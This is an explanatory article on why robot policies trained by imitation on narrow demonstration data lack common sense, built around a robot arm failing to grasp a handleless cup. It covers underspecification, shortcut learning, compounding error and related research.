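# Why AI systems trained on narrow data lack common sense: the example of grasping a cup by the handle or the rim

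## What is the cup example, and what do "common sense" and "narrow data" mean?

The cup example illustrates a common weakness in AI systems: they can do a task well and still fail on a version of it that people would hardly notice was different. A robot arm learns to pick up mugs from recordings in which its gripper always closes on the handle, and it becomes good at this. Then someone sets down a cup that has no handle. The arm moves to the side of the cup, roughly where a handle would stick out, and closes on air. A person would take the cup by the rim or around the body, probably without noticing that there was anything to decide. ("Cup" covers any drinking vessel of this kind, and a mug is a cup with a handle.)

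The story is a thought experiment, not an account of a particular trial. A real arm might fail in another way, such as stopping short or knocking the cup over, or it might by luck get a hold on the body. The example is useful because the robot lacks so little. Its arm is strong enough, its camera can see the cup, and its gripper could lift the cup by another part.

### Handle, rim or body

Many research arms end in a two-finger gripper, which has two flat, parallel fingers that slide together. To hold a handle, the fingers close on it from both sides, often with one finger inside the loop. *Pose-Agnostic Robotic Functional Grasping via Observation-Action Canonicalization* (2026), which presents a mug-grasping system called AnyMug, explains that this is harder than it looks because handles are thin and curved and vary a good deal between mugs, so a small error in locating the handle can spoil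 the grasp.

To hold a cup by the rim, the gripper comes down from above with one finger inside the cup and one outside, then pinches the wall. A finger may hit the top of the wall on the way down. *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (2022) counted a mug-lifting trial as a failure if the gripper struck the mug too hard before grasping it, for instance when a fingertip hit the rim.

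To hold a cup by its body, a gripper must fit a finger on either side of it, and many grippers do not open that wide. *Generalization Guarantees for Imitation Learning* (2020) reports tests on 25 real mugs. At least sixteen were more than 8 cm across, too wide for a gripper that opens to 8 cm, and one was 12.7 cm. So a robot sometimes cannot use the grip that a person might try first, and the obvious way to hold a cup depends partly on the hand.

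The handle can be the wrong target for two reasons. The cup may have no handle, as in the story, or it may have one but still be easier to grasp by the rim or the body, because the handle is jammed against a wall so that no finger fits behind it, or because the loop is too small for the gripper. The mug against the wall is arguably the harder problem, because it looks much like the mugs the robot has always lifted and the obstacle is in its surroundings. A cup without a handle looks different from everything in the recordings, which gives the robot some chance of detecting that the situation is new.

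The robot also can't simply switch to the rim whenever it is unsure. The AnyMug paper notes that using a mug successfully often requires holding the handle, not the body. Researchers at Georgia Tech built a system called CAGE that considers what an object is for, what it is made of and whether it is full. With it, a robot can learn, for example, not to hold a hot cup of tea by its opening. *It's a mug's game*, a 2018 news report in The Register on a robot at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, called it common sense to hold a mug by its handle. That is about right for a person with a hot drink, but knowing when to hold the mug another way is at least as much a part of common sense.

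### How the robot learned

A robot's policy is a learned function that turns what the robot senses, along with any instruction, into its next movement. The policy in the cup example comes from demonstrations, which are recordings of the task done correctly, usually by a person steering the robot remotely. Imitation learning adjusts the policy until, given the recorded camera images, it produces nearly the same movements as in the demonstrations.

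What the policy learns depends on the training distribution, which is the range of situations in the training data and how often each occurs. In the cup example, every cup in the data is a mug with a reachable handle, so a handleless cup is out of distribution, meaning that it is unlike the situations in the data. Whether an object is out of distribution depends on the training data, not on how unusual the object is elsewhere. A robot trained in a teahouse, where handleless cups are normal, might fail to grasp a mug.

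Generalisation is success on cases that were not in the training data, and it comes in degrees. A robot trained on red mugs with round handles generalises if it can lift a blue mug or one with a square handle. Lifting a cup with no handle requires more generalisation because the robot has to move differently. Some new mugs are also harder than others. In one set of trials in *Generalization Guarantees for Imitation Learning*, the arm failed to grasp only one mug, which was oddly shaped, with a base wider than its rim.

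Physical Intelligence, which builds general-purpose models for controlling robots, considers generalisation a bigger obstacle than agility or dexterity. *Physical Intelligence's Vision-Language-Action Model, π₀.₅, Delivers a More Generalized Robot Brain* quotes the company's explanation of why most commercial robots work in factories and warehouses. If a robot stays in one building, and its owners decide in advance which objects it will meet and where, a method that generalises only weakly can do very well. For example, a factory could use only mugs with handles and never discover that its robots couldn't pick up a cup without one.

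### Two definitions of common sense

The older definition comes from John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence". In *Programs with Common Sense* (1959), he wrote that a program has common sense if it automatically works out a wide enough range of immediate consequences from what it already knows and anything it is told. Suppose a program knows that its gripper can pinch anything thin and rigid, and that cups have thin, rigid walls. If it is told that a cup has no handle, a program with common sense in McCarthy's sense would conclude that it can grasp the cup by the rim, without being given a rule about rims.

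In *Programs with Common Sense*, McCarthy also wrote that it is not hard to get a machine to make simple changes in its behaviour that the programmer has anticipated. The paper's example is Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which improved the weights it gave to different features of a position. But McCarthy thought no existing or proposed scheme could discover a new abstract principle of the game. A robot that shifts its fingers a little for a fatter handle is making an anticipated change, while giving up on handles altogether is closer to discovering a new principle.

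This definition's weakness, for a robot, is that it relies on sentences. McCarthy held that a program must be capable of being told something before it can learn it, but much of what people know about holding things is hard to put into words. Most people could say that a cup can be held by its rim, for example, but few could say how hard to squeeze. *AI still lacks "common" sense, 70 years later*, an essay by Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, describes commonsense reasoning as dealing with things that are obvious to people but hard to specify for a machine.

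In a 2025 interview, Patel's *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, Sergey Levine, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley and a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, gave a looser working definition of common sense as the ability to make reasonable guesses about what might happen without having to make the mistake first. His example is a sign warning of a slippery floor, which lets anyone who reads it guess what may happen if they walk on, without having to fall first. Levine thinks robots can now get such guesses from models trained on text and images. For the cup, the relevant guess is that fingers closing beside its smooth wall will grasp nothing.

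Levine's definition is less demanding than McCarthy's in one respect, because it requires only a reasonable guess, while McCarthy wanted deductions. It is also more closely tied to action. Under both definitions, a robot with common sense should pick another grip on its first attempt, without having seen that grip demonstrated on a handleless cup or having failed repeatedly beforehand. A robot that had watched ten thousand handleless cups being lifted would also succeed, but its success would not be evidence of common sense, so judging whether a machine has common sense requires knowing what was in its training data.

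### Narrow data

Data are narrow when few of the factors that matter vary in them, however many examples they contain. Suppose six features of the cup task can each take two values: the cup has a handle or not, is slim or wide, has a thin or a thick wall, is full or empty, stands free or against something, and is to be drunk from or put away. That makes 2⁶ = 64 kinds of situation. Recordings that contain only mugs, which have handles, can cover at most 32 of them. If every mug is also empty, standing free and about to be put away, only width and wall thickness can vary, and the recordings cover four. Ten thousand more recordings of this sort would add no new kinds of situation, even if the mugs came in every colour and stood at every spot on the table.

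Data can therefore be broad in one respect and narrow in another, and it most needs to be broad in the respects that change when the robot is put to use. It can also be narrow in the grips it shows. If the demonstrator always takes the handle, the recordings contain no example of anyone choosing the rim, even on a mug where the rim would have been easier. This matters when the mug stands against the wall, where the handle may be hard to reach.

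Running for a long time does not prove that a system works broadly either. Helix 02, an earlier control system from the California humanoid robot maker Figure, ran a logistics operation by itself for 200 hours. But according to Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas* (2026), it depended on data collected in the same surroundings where the robot would later work. Alper Canberk, a research director at Sunday Robotics, said in WFTV's *Home robots still struggle with real-world navigation and tasks* that a model may be learning "transferable structure or simply exploiting familiarity". A test in the familiar room cannot distinguish the two, because both lead to success there. Similarly, testing a policy on more mugs with handles cannot show whether it has learned something general about lifting or only a shortcut, which is a cue that predicts the right answer in the training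 data but has no causal bearing on it.

### Moravec's paradox, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Handling a cup can be difficult even for machines that do many other things well. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that it was fairly easy to get computers to perform at an adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. This is called Moravec's paradox. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) gives the usual explanation, that evolution tuned human minds for handling objects and hardly at all for calculus, so people notice the effort of mathematics and overlook the effort of picking things up. It adds that people do not post instructions on the web for moving an arm to scrub a greasy pan, because everyone already knows how and nobody can quite put it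 into words.

The gap was clear at the end of 2026. On November 20 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, which he had found with Anthropic's AI model Claude. Alpöge writes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and within a day the Lean and Mathlib communities had certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Less than two weeks later, DeGeurin (2026) reported in *Robots are finally folding towels* that robots were finally getting the hang of folding a single towel, one of their trickiest tasks so far.

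Robots are improving quickly, though, and the best recent test is directly relevant to the cup example because it used objects new to the robot. In September 2026, Figure tested a system called Helix 2.5 in 30 homes from which it had collected no data. The robot had to tidy a living room, fold towels and make beds. According to Infobae, none of the toys, towels or bedding had appeared in the data that taught the robot its tasks, a half-finished job earned no credit, and any human intervention for safety counted as a failure. The robot had three minutes to fold a towel, and the towel's four corners had to be within about an inch of one another. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* reports that the robot completed the whole task in 56% of trials, against 9% for an otherwise comparable system without the same preliminary training on a large dataset of human behaviour. Broader data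 helped a lot, but the robot still failed more than four trials in ten, and according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, Figure cautions that general humanoid robotics is not solved.

Counted trials like these are better evidence than the videos in which most people see robots. Newman (2026), in *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, points out that a clip may show the one success in a hundred attempts, or a scene arranged to avoid whatever the robot cannot yet do. A single success is also weak evidence that a robot is ready for daily use, because building a robot to do a task once is much easier than building one to do it hundreds of times a day for years, as Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* notes.

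A single model can know the right thing to do and still fail to do it. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) put five recent Claude models through six everyday scenarios, first as written descriptions and then with the model steering a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in writing, but they often misread their surroundings when steering the robot, and one, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the scenarios to bring out failures, so this rate is not an estimate of how often it would happen in a real kitchen.

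## What does a robot learn from watching cups lifted by the handle?

Many policies would reproduce the cup demonstrations equally well, but only some of them would also lift a cup without a handle.

### From recordings to a policy

A demonstration enters training as a list of pairs, each made up of an observation (what the sensors picked up at one moment) and an action (the movement the person steering the robot made then). The pairs can be very simple. For mug grasping in *Generalization Guarantees for Imitation Learning*, the observation is one overhead depth image of 128 by 128 pixels, each giving a distance. The action is four numbers, three for the gripper's position and one for its rotation. Neither the image nor the numbers record why a person chose that spot. The researchers specified five grasps along the mug's rim in each of 60 simulated scenes, and collecting all 300 pairs took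 them about an hour.

Behaviour cloning, the simplest kind of imitation learning, trains a policy to predict the action in each pair from the observation. The loss measures how wrong the predictions are. For continuous quantities such as positions and angles, it is usually the squared error. If o is an observation, a the demonstrated action and π(o) the policy's output, the loss is the average of ‖π(o) − a‖² over all the pairs. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), a survey, calls this kind of direct prediction the most straightforward approach, and *Investigating Behavior Cloning from Few Demonstrations for Autonomous Driving* (2026) applies the same method to a car's steering and acceleration. Some robots instead pick from a short list of moves. For them, *Ratatouille* (2025), which trains robots to move among pedestrians, gives the standard alternative, the log loss. This is minus the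 logarithm of the probability that the policy gave to the expert's move. It is 0 if that probability was 100%, about 0.7 if it was 50%, and 4.6 if it was 1%.

Suppose the policy has one adjustable number, w, and sends the gripper in the direction w × (direction of the handle). Training starts with w = 0.5. The handle of the first mug points 40 degrees to the right, and the person moved the gripper to 40 degrees. The policy outputs 0.5 × 40 = 20 degrees, so the squared error is (20 − 40)² = 400. The slope of the error with respect to w is 2 × (20 − 40) × 40 = −1,600. To reduce the error, the update multiplies this slope by a small step size, say 0.0001, and subtracts the result from w, which raises w by 0.16 to 0.66. The policy now outputs 26.4 degrees for the same mug, and the squared error falls to about 185. After many such updates, w is close to 1 and the gripper moves in the direction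 the handle points. A real policy has millions of adjustable numbers and starts from pixels instead of a known handle direction, but its training repeats the same step.

After training, the numbers stay fixed. If the handle of a new mug points 65 degrees to the left, the formula sends the gripper 65 degrees to the left, even if no training mug stood that way, so the policy has generalised. With a handleless cup, the toy formula has no handle angle to multiply. A real network still has input to process, because every image has pixels. A shadow or a printed logo may produce the numbers inside the network that a handle normally produces, and the rest of the network then turns them into a movement.

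### Two rules that fit every mug

Rule A is "close on the handle". Rule B is "close on a part narrow enough for the gripper and strong enough to bear the weight", where "narrow enough" includes room for a finger on each side. A mug's handle and rim may both qualify, so the order of preference under Rule B is the handle, then the rim, then the body.

Suppose the training set has a thousand mugs, all standing free, with sound handles that the gripper can close on. The person closed the gripper on the handle every time, and Rule A sends it to the same place. Rule B does too, because each handle passes the tests for width and strength and comes first in the order. Both rules therefore have a squared error of zero on all thousand mugs. The slope of the error is also zero, so no update would move a policy from one rule to the other. Adding more mugs of the same sort would not change this.

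The rules give different results only for objects that are not in the recordings. The table applies only if each cup has a thin, undamaged rim within reach.

| Situation | Rule A: the handle | Rule B: a narrow, strong part |
|---|---|---|
| Cup with no handle | Has no target, so the policy outputs some other movement, such as closing on air beside the cup | Pinches the rim |
| Mug with its handle against a wall | Goes for the handle, and a finger hits the wall | Finds no room for a finger behind the handle, so pinches the rim |
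| Mug whose handle is too thick | Goes for the handle, and the fingers cannot get round it | Pinches the rim |

Other rules fit the same thousand mugs. One is Rule B without the check for finger room. A robot following it would cope with the missing handle and the thick handle but would still hit the wall. Another is "close on whatever sticks out furthest".

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls this situation underspecification, meaning that a training procedure could return many predictors that score equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Its simplest example is an epidemic model. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at a daily rate of β − 1/D, where β is the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease and D is the number of days they stay infectious. The growth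 rate is 0.2 both when β = 0.3 and D = 10 and when β = 0.7 and D = 2, so both pairs of values fit early case counts equally well. But in the model, about 30% of the population is ill at the peak with the first pair, and under 5% with the second.

The same happens in large networks. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier on the same pictures, changing only the random seed, which sets the arbitrary numbers that training starts from. On ordinary test pictures, the copies scored 75.9% on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. A copy's score on the ordinary pictures was almost useless for predicting its score on the pixelated ones. The study tested classifiers, not robot arms, and changing the seed probably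 produces only a few of the rules that fit the training data. Still, the results suggest that two arms trained on identical recordings could behave differently on a handleless cup, and that their training scores might not reveal this.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases where the wrong cue improves the training score. Their example of the latter is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on surgical ink, because doctors had drawn around the lesions they judged to be cancerous. The cup example can easily become such a case. If Rule B had no preference for handles and took the easiest part to grip, it would choose the rim on some training mugs where the person had taken the handle out of habit. Rule B would count as wrong on those mugs, and training would push the policy towards Rule A. Since people do have habits, this is probably closer to what happens with real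 recordings. Even when the two rules score equally well in training, it is not equally likely to produce either one, because networks tend to settle on cues that are easy to pick up.

### Averaging two good approaches

A squared-error policy can also go wrong on a mug it has seen many times. Suppose the handle points directly away from the arm, so the person has to reach around the mug. The gripper sets off 90 degrees to the left in half the recordings and 90 degrees to the right in the other half, and both routes work.

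A policy that always goes right has no error on half the recordings and an error of 180 degrees on the rest, so its average squared error is (0 + 32,400) / 2 = 16,200. A policy that goes straight ahead is 90 degrees off every time, for an average of 8,100. Squared error is smallest at the mean, so the loss is lowest for a movement that nobody demonstrated and that drives the gripper into the mug. If seven recordings in ten went right, the best output would be 36 degrees to the right, which would still hit the mug. Rim grasps have the same problem, because the average of several points spread around a rim lies in the mouth of the mug, where there is nothing to hold. The mug-grasping policy in *Generalization Guarantees for Imitation Learning* avoids this with an extra random input, so that different values of that input give different grasps along the rim.

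Diffusion policies are now a common way to train robots on recorded actions. *Diffusion Policy* (Chi, Xu and colleagues, 2023) adapted the method from image generators. In training, the program adds a known amount of random noise to a recorded sequence of actions and trains a network to predict that noise from the noisy sequence and the camera images. In use, the policy starts from pure noise, subtracts some of the noise the network predicts, and repeats until a clean sequence of movements remains. In the paper's tests on real robots, ten rounds took about a tenth of a second. The robot carries out part of the sequence, takes new images and starts again.

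The network still trains on squared error, but it averages left and right only at first. When the sequence is nearly all noise, the best guess at the original lies roughly between the two. Chance soon tips the sequence to one side. Once it is at about 70 degrees right, it is very unlikely to have come from a recording that went left, so the best guess is close to 90 degrees right. Each further round moves the sequence closer to a recording that went right. Chi and colleagues show this with a T-shaped block that a robot can push from either side. Their policy went left in some runs and right in others, but kept to one side within each run.

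In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) ran tests on 28 benchmarks and found little support for the usual view, given in *Hyper-DP3* (2026), that this ability is a main reason diffusion policies beat plain behaviour cloning. They used flow models, which are closely related to diffusion policies. When they gave squared-error policies the same network designs, the two kinds performed about equally on most tasks, and the flow policies were clearly better only on a few that need high precision. Pan and colleagues also drew 64 actions from a flow policy for the same observation and used the average. If the policy had held two distinct approaches, averaging them should have sharply reduced success. Instead, success fell only from 80% to 76% on a task of hanging up a tool, and from 97% to 95% on the T-shaped block. On that block, at a point where left and right were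 equally good, all of their samples went to the same side.

Pan and colleagues' explanation is that demonstrations are few and observations are detailed, so the data rarely contain two nearly identical images with conflicting actions. A policy can then go left for one image and right for a slightly different one. Training with squared error can still average conflicting actions, but this seems to do less damage in practice than is often assumed. Pan and colleagues attribute the advantage of flow policies mainly to refining the action in several steps, with noise added during training. This kept the actions closer to ones an expert might take, even when the robot had strayed from the situations in its training data.

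A diffusion policy reproduces the variety in its demonstrations, but that is not much help with a handleless cup. If every demonstration ends at a handle, so does every movement the policy can be expected to produce. It can select a left or right approach to the handle, but it has no way to add the rim as an option, because Rule A and Rule B fit the recordings equally well under this loss too.

### A movement for every image

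In *Demystifying Diffusion Policies*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) used cups to examine what a diffusion policy does with unfamiliar images. They trained the policy on 30 demonstrations, each with the cup in a different position. The positions were spread over a table, except for an empty square in the middle. Then they put the cup between the training positions, slid it through the empty square and out of the fixed camera's view, and added distractions such as a hammer and a roll of tape. They also replaced the fixed camera's image with a picture of a cat or a dog.

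They scored each resulting movement by how close it was to the training movements. A score of 1 means the arm exactly repeated the nearest training movement, and 0.5 means it moved halfway between the nearest two. The scores stayed close to 1. When a cup was between two training positions, the arm repeated the movement for one of them. If the policy had learned how movement should vary with position, a cup midway between the two should have scored about 0.5. For very strange images, including the cat and the dog, the arm repeated the same one or two training movements.

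He and colleagues conclude that the policy works much like a lookup table: it finds the most similar training image and replays the movement stored with it. To check this, they built a real lookup table, which also succeeded on every familiar cup position while using less than a hundredth of the memory. They limit the claim to small datasets and expect that policies trained on far more data may generalise properly. The narrow set of recordings in the cup example is much closer to those small datasets.

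The policy always outputs a movement. It is a function, so it has an output for every possible input, and every output is a movement because every training pair contained one. This is also true of a policy that chooses from a list. The indoor navigation policy in *Generalization Guarantees for Imitation Learning* gives probabilities to four moves (forward, backward, left and right), and the robot makes the most probable one. The probabilities add up to 1 whatever the camera shows, so there is always a most probable move. *Imitating Driver Behavior with Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) describes behaviour cloning as "forced to generalize" where it has little or no data.

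Adding "stop and ask" to the robot's list of actions would not be enough by itself. Unless the recordings include people stopping in front of cups they could not lift, the policy with the lowest loss gives "stop and ask" a probability of zero. A robot can have a separate check for unfamiliar objects, but imitation does not provide one.

### How small errors grow

A policy that sends the arm ten commands a second for ten seconds makes 100 predictions, and each movement changes what the camera sees next. If the gripper drifts a centimetre to the left, the next image may resemble nothing in the recordings, because the person never drifted there. The next prediction is then more likely to be wrong, and the gripper may drift further, a problem called compounding error.

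Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, calculated how much a learned policy's mistakes can compound. Let ε be the policy's chance of a mistake in situations that the demonstrator encountered, and T the number of steps. If each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1, the policy's total penalty can exceed the demonstrator's by as much as T²ε. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the bound is 10, or 10 extra mistakes if each has a penalty of 1. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, the expected number would be Tε = 0.1. Doubling the task to 200 steps quadruples the bound to 40.

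The square comes from adding up the steps that each mistake can spoil. A mistake at the first step can spoil all 100 steps, one at the second step can spoil 99, and so on. With a 0.001 chance of a mistake at each step, the expected number of spoiled steps is about 0.001 × (100 + 99 + … + 1), or roughly 5, which is half the bound. This is a worst case, in which the policy never recovers, but *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) points to problems where the number of spoiled steps does grow with the square of the task's length.

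Ross and colleagues also proposed a remedy called DAgger ("dataset aggregation"). The learned policy acts, the expert labels each situation the policy reaches with the correct action, and the policy is retrained with these examples added. The training data then include the policy's own mistakes and how to correct them. If the expert could take over after any single mistake and keep the total it adds to at most u mistakes, the policy makes roughly uTε extra mistakes, where ε is now the error rate in situations the policy reaches. With u = 3 and the other numbers as before, that is 0.3 extra mistakes instead of 10.

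Later work has revised the estimate both up and down. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the outlook can be much better even without an expert available to consult. They assumed that the policy trains on the log loss, that it uses the same network at every step, that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, and that the network can represent the expert's behaviour exactly. Under those conditions, the guaranteed limit on how far the imitator falls short of the expert grows in proportion to the length of the task, not to its square. If the total reward has a fixed ceiling, the limit doesn't grow with length at all. This applies to lifting a cup, because a successful lift counts once however many steps it takes. In their tests with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make the imitator worse. However,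 the assumption that the network can represent the expert's behaviour exactly is demanding for cups, because a person who adjusts their grip by feel is using information that a camera-only policy doesn't have.

In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) found a much more pessimistic result for movements that can take any value. The earlier guarantees require the policy to match the expert's action exactly most of the time. A policy can do this when it chooses between left and right, but one that should output 40 degrees will almost always be at least slightly off. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that there are tasks in which such errors grow exponentially with the number of steps, even though the physical system is stable, meaning that a disturbance would die out if left alone. For example, if an error grows by 10% at each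 step, a hundredth of a millimetre becomes about 14 centimetres after 100 steps.

The proof uses a form of underspecification in which the learner faces two possible systems and has too little data to tell which one is real. The expert's corrections for either system would destabilise the other, so a policy that copies the expert closely risks making things worse. In the paper's simulation of such a task, sending no commands eventually did better than any learned policy.

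The result applies to smooth policies that always give the same output for the same input, or that add only a fixed amount of noise. Training with squared error usually produces such a policy. Simchowitz and colleagues found that errors grew less with diffusion policies, and less still when the robot carried out several predicted actions before looking again. Demonstrations that vary enough around the ideal path also limit the growth. But if the system is unstable, some tasks make exponential growth unavoidable for any method that learns only from recordings. The proof concerns specially constructed cases, and Foster and colleagues' walking robot did not show exponential growth even though its actions were also continuous, so such growth is possible but not the rule.

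Compounding error and the choice between Rule A and Rule B are separate problems. The grasping policy in *Generalization Guarantees for Imitation Learning* makes one prediction per mug and then carries out the grasp without looking again, so errors can't compound across predictions. A policy of that type trained only on handle grasps could still close the gripper on air beside a handleless cup. DAgger wouldn't prevent this if every practice object were a mug with a reachable handle, because the expert's corrections would all lead back to the handle.

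## Why does training settle on the wrong cue?

Much of the early evidence that networks rely on easy cues comes from image recognition, where a researcher can put an object in front of a new background and check whether the network's label changes.

### Animals in unfamiliar places

In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) ran three photographs of cows through a commercial image-labelling service. The service labelled cows in a pasture "cow" with 99% confidence. For cows on a beach, the top five labels included "water" and "seashore" but no animal. For a third picture, also at the seaside, the closest label was "mammal". Most photographs of cows have grass in them, so a classifier can do well on cows by detecting grass.

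Three photographs are weak evidence, so Beery and colleagues also built a larger test from camera traps, which are cameras left in the wild that take a picture when something warm or moving passes. Each trap stays in one place, so its background hardly changes, and no photographer chooses the shot. The test used 57,868 images from 20 places in the American Southwest. The researchers trained a classifier to identify 15 kinds of animal using images from ten of the places, then tested it on images taken there on other days and on images from nine new places. The region and the mix of animals were much the same, but the classifier got 19% of the images wrong at the familiar places and 41% at the new ones.

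Removing most of the scenery greatly reduced the classifier's errors but didn't close the gap between familiar and new places. When the researchers cropped each picture to a box around the animal, the error fell to 8% at familiar places and 20% at new ones. The boxes still contained a little background, and the traps also differed in lighting and camera type, so the classifier had other cues to depend on. *WildIng* (2026) presents a newer wildlife model and evaluates it on these pictures and on images from the Serengeti.

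### Household objects at odd angles

In most photographs people share, chairs stand upright and mugs sit on tables or desks. To avoid these patterns, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid nearly 6,000 people to photograph objects in their own homes for *ObjectNet*. A program chose one of four rooms, one of three camera angles and one of 50 object rotations for each picture. They collected 50,000 test images of 313 kinds of object, including mugs and drinking cups.

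The six classifiers tested dated from 2012 to 2018 and were all trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. On the 113 kinds of object that both collections contain, their performance was 40–45% lower on the new pictures than on ImageNet. The later classifiers did better on both collections, but the gap stayed about as wide. People named around 95% of the objects correctly in a preliminary check.

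Since the rooms, camera angles and rotations were random, Barbu and colleagues could measure how much each affected accuracy. Accuracy differed between the best and worst settings by about 15% for the room, 20% for the rotation and 15% for the camera angle. On pictures with only the favourable settings, accuracy mostly returned to its ImageNet level. So the classifiers could recognise many of these objects, as long as they were in their usual places and poses.

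Extra training on the varied pictures helped slowly. One classifier at first scored 29% on the shared kinds of object. Retraining its last layer on 8 new pictures of each kind raised this to 39%, 16 raised it to 45%, and 64 raised it to only 50%.

### Grass, paint and elephant skin

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) argues that learned shortcuts are the common cause of many such failures. In its simplest example, a small network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could therefore tell them apart in at least three ways: by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, because the moons are smaller. A person would use shape, but the network used position. When the stars and moons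 were moved to other corners, it did no better than guessing.

Testing on held-out pictures would never have revealed this, because they have the same stars in the same corners. The pneumonia detector that Geirhos and colleagues describe had a similar flaw. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and some hospitals had more pneumonia than others. As a result, it worked well on X-rays from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on those from others. Animals also learn unintended cues. Experimenters once found that rats were telling apart a maze's subtly different wall colours by smelling the paint. The rats had seemed to be seeing the difference, which was odd given their poor colour vision.

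The kind of network also matters. The network that relied on position was fully connected, meaning that it has separate adjustable numbers for every spot in the picture. A convolutional network applies the same small filters everywhere, and Geirhos and colleagues note that this design would have prevented the network from using position in the same way. But it doesn't prevent other shortcuts. Standard image networks rely heavily on surface texture, so they label a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin "elephant".

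The elephant skin resembles the cup example more than the grass does. Wrinkled grey skin is part of being an elephant, while grass is unrelated to being a cow, and the network's mistake is to treat the skin as the whole definition. Similarly, a handle does hold up a mug, so a policy that heads for handles has learned something true about mugs, but it closes the gripper only for a handle. The recordings may also contain cues that are more like the grass, such as the colour of the table or a habit of always setting the mug down with its handle towards the window.

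### Vision models in 2025 and 2026

Those classifiers are all old, and their scores shouldn't be taken to describe current systems. Today's leading vision models have learned from far more pictures and text, and are unlikely to misidentify the cow on the beach. But a related weakness persisted into 2025, where a model recognises a familiar object and then reports what such objects usually look like instead of what the image shows.

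In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) made small changes to pictures of well-known things, such as adding a fifth leg to a puma, a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo or an extra row to a chessboard. They asked five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, to count the legs, stripes or rows. The models scored 100% on unaltered pictures. They averaged 17% across the seven kinds of test, which also included optical illusions and patterned grids, and 2% on animals with an extra leg. About three-quarters of their answers were the familiar ones, such as four legs for the puma. People working under a time limit scored between about 45% and 96%.

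Information about the extra leg seems to reach the models. Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of the models' image-processing stage, and it could count the legs with 95% accuracy. The error comes later, when what the model has learned about pumas outweighs what is in the picture. Telling the models to double-check hardly helped, but removing the background raised average accuracy from 17% to 38% and cut the share of familiar answers from 76% to 35%.

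Newer models' scores on this test vary widely. In the results accompanying ByteDance's *Seed2.0*, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 21%, GPT-5.2 28%, Gemini 3 Pro 51% and Seed2.0 Pro 77%. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 both scored above 90% on an ordinary counting test, so they can count, but they went wrong when the right count was unexpected. Seed2.0 Pro's score suggests that training can largely remove this weakness.

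The latest models are even better at visual puzzles, though most still do worse on unfamiliar ones. *AdaLoop* (2026) reports results on 24 visual tasks, such as jigsaws, folding and counting points, each with an "in distribution" and an "out of distribution" version. GPT-6 Astra got 93% right in distribution and 81% out of distribution, Gemini 4 Argon 88% and 73%, and Claude Opus 5.5 71% and 49%. Those labels refer to the benchmark's own split, and the models answered without training on its tasks, so part of the drop may be because the out-of-distribution versions are harder.

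### Why the easy cue wins

Underspecification leaves more than one rule open, and simplicity bias largely explains which one training picks. Simplicity bias is the tendency of networks to learn simple patterns before complicated ones. In a related way, networks also tend to favour cues with high variance, meaning cues whose values differ a lot from one example to the next. A toy policy with two adjustable numbers can show both tendencies.

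Suppose half the mugs in the recordings have their handle on the right and the gripper goes right (+1), and the other half have it on the left and the gripper goes left (−1). All the mugs with the handle on the right are on a dark table, and all the others are on a pale one. The handle cue is +1 for right and −1 for left. The table cue is larger, +3 for dark and −3 for pale, because the table fills most of the picture while the handle covers few pixels. The policy's output is a × (handle cue) + b × (table cue), and a and b both start at zero.

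At the start, the slope of the squared error for each number is −2 times the average of (correct movement × cue), which is −2 for a and −6 for b. With a step size of 0.01, the first update makes a = 0.02 and b = 0.06. Every later update also moves b three times as far as a, so b is always three times a. Training stops when the output equals the correct movement, at a = 0.1 and b = 0.3. The handle then contributes 0.1 to the output and the table contributes 0.3 × 3 = 0.9.

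This policy makes no errors on the recordings. But if a mug on the pale table has its handle on the right, the output is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, and the gripper goes left. A policy with a = 1 and b = 0 would have fitted the recordings just as well and gone right. Training that starts from zero doesn't produce that policy, because the table's cue was three times as large as the handle's and ended up with nine times the influence.

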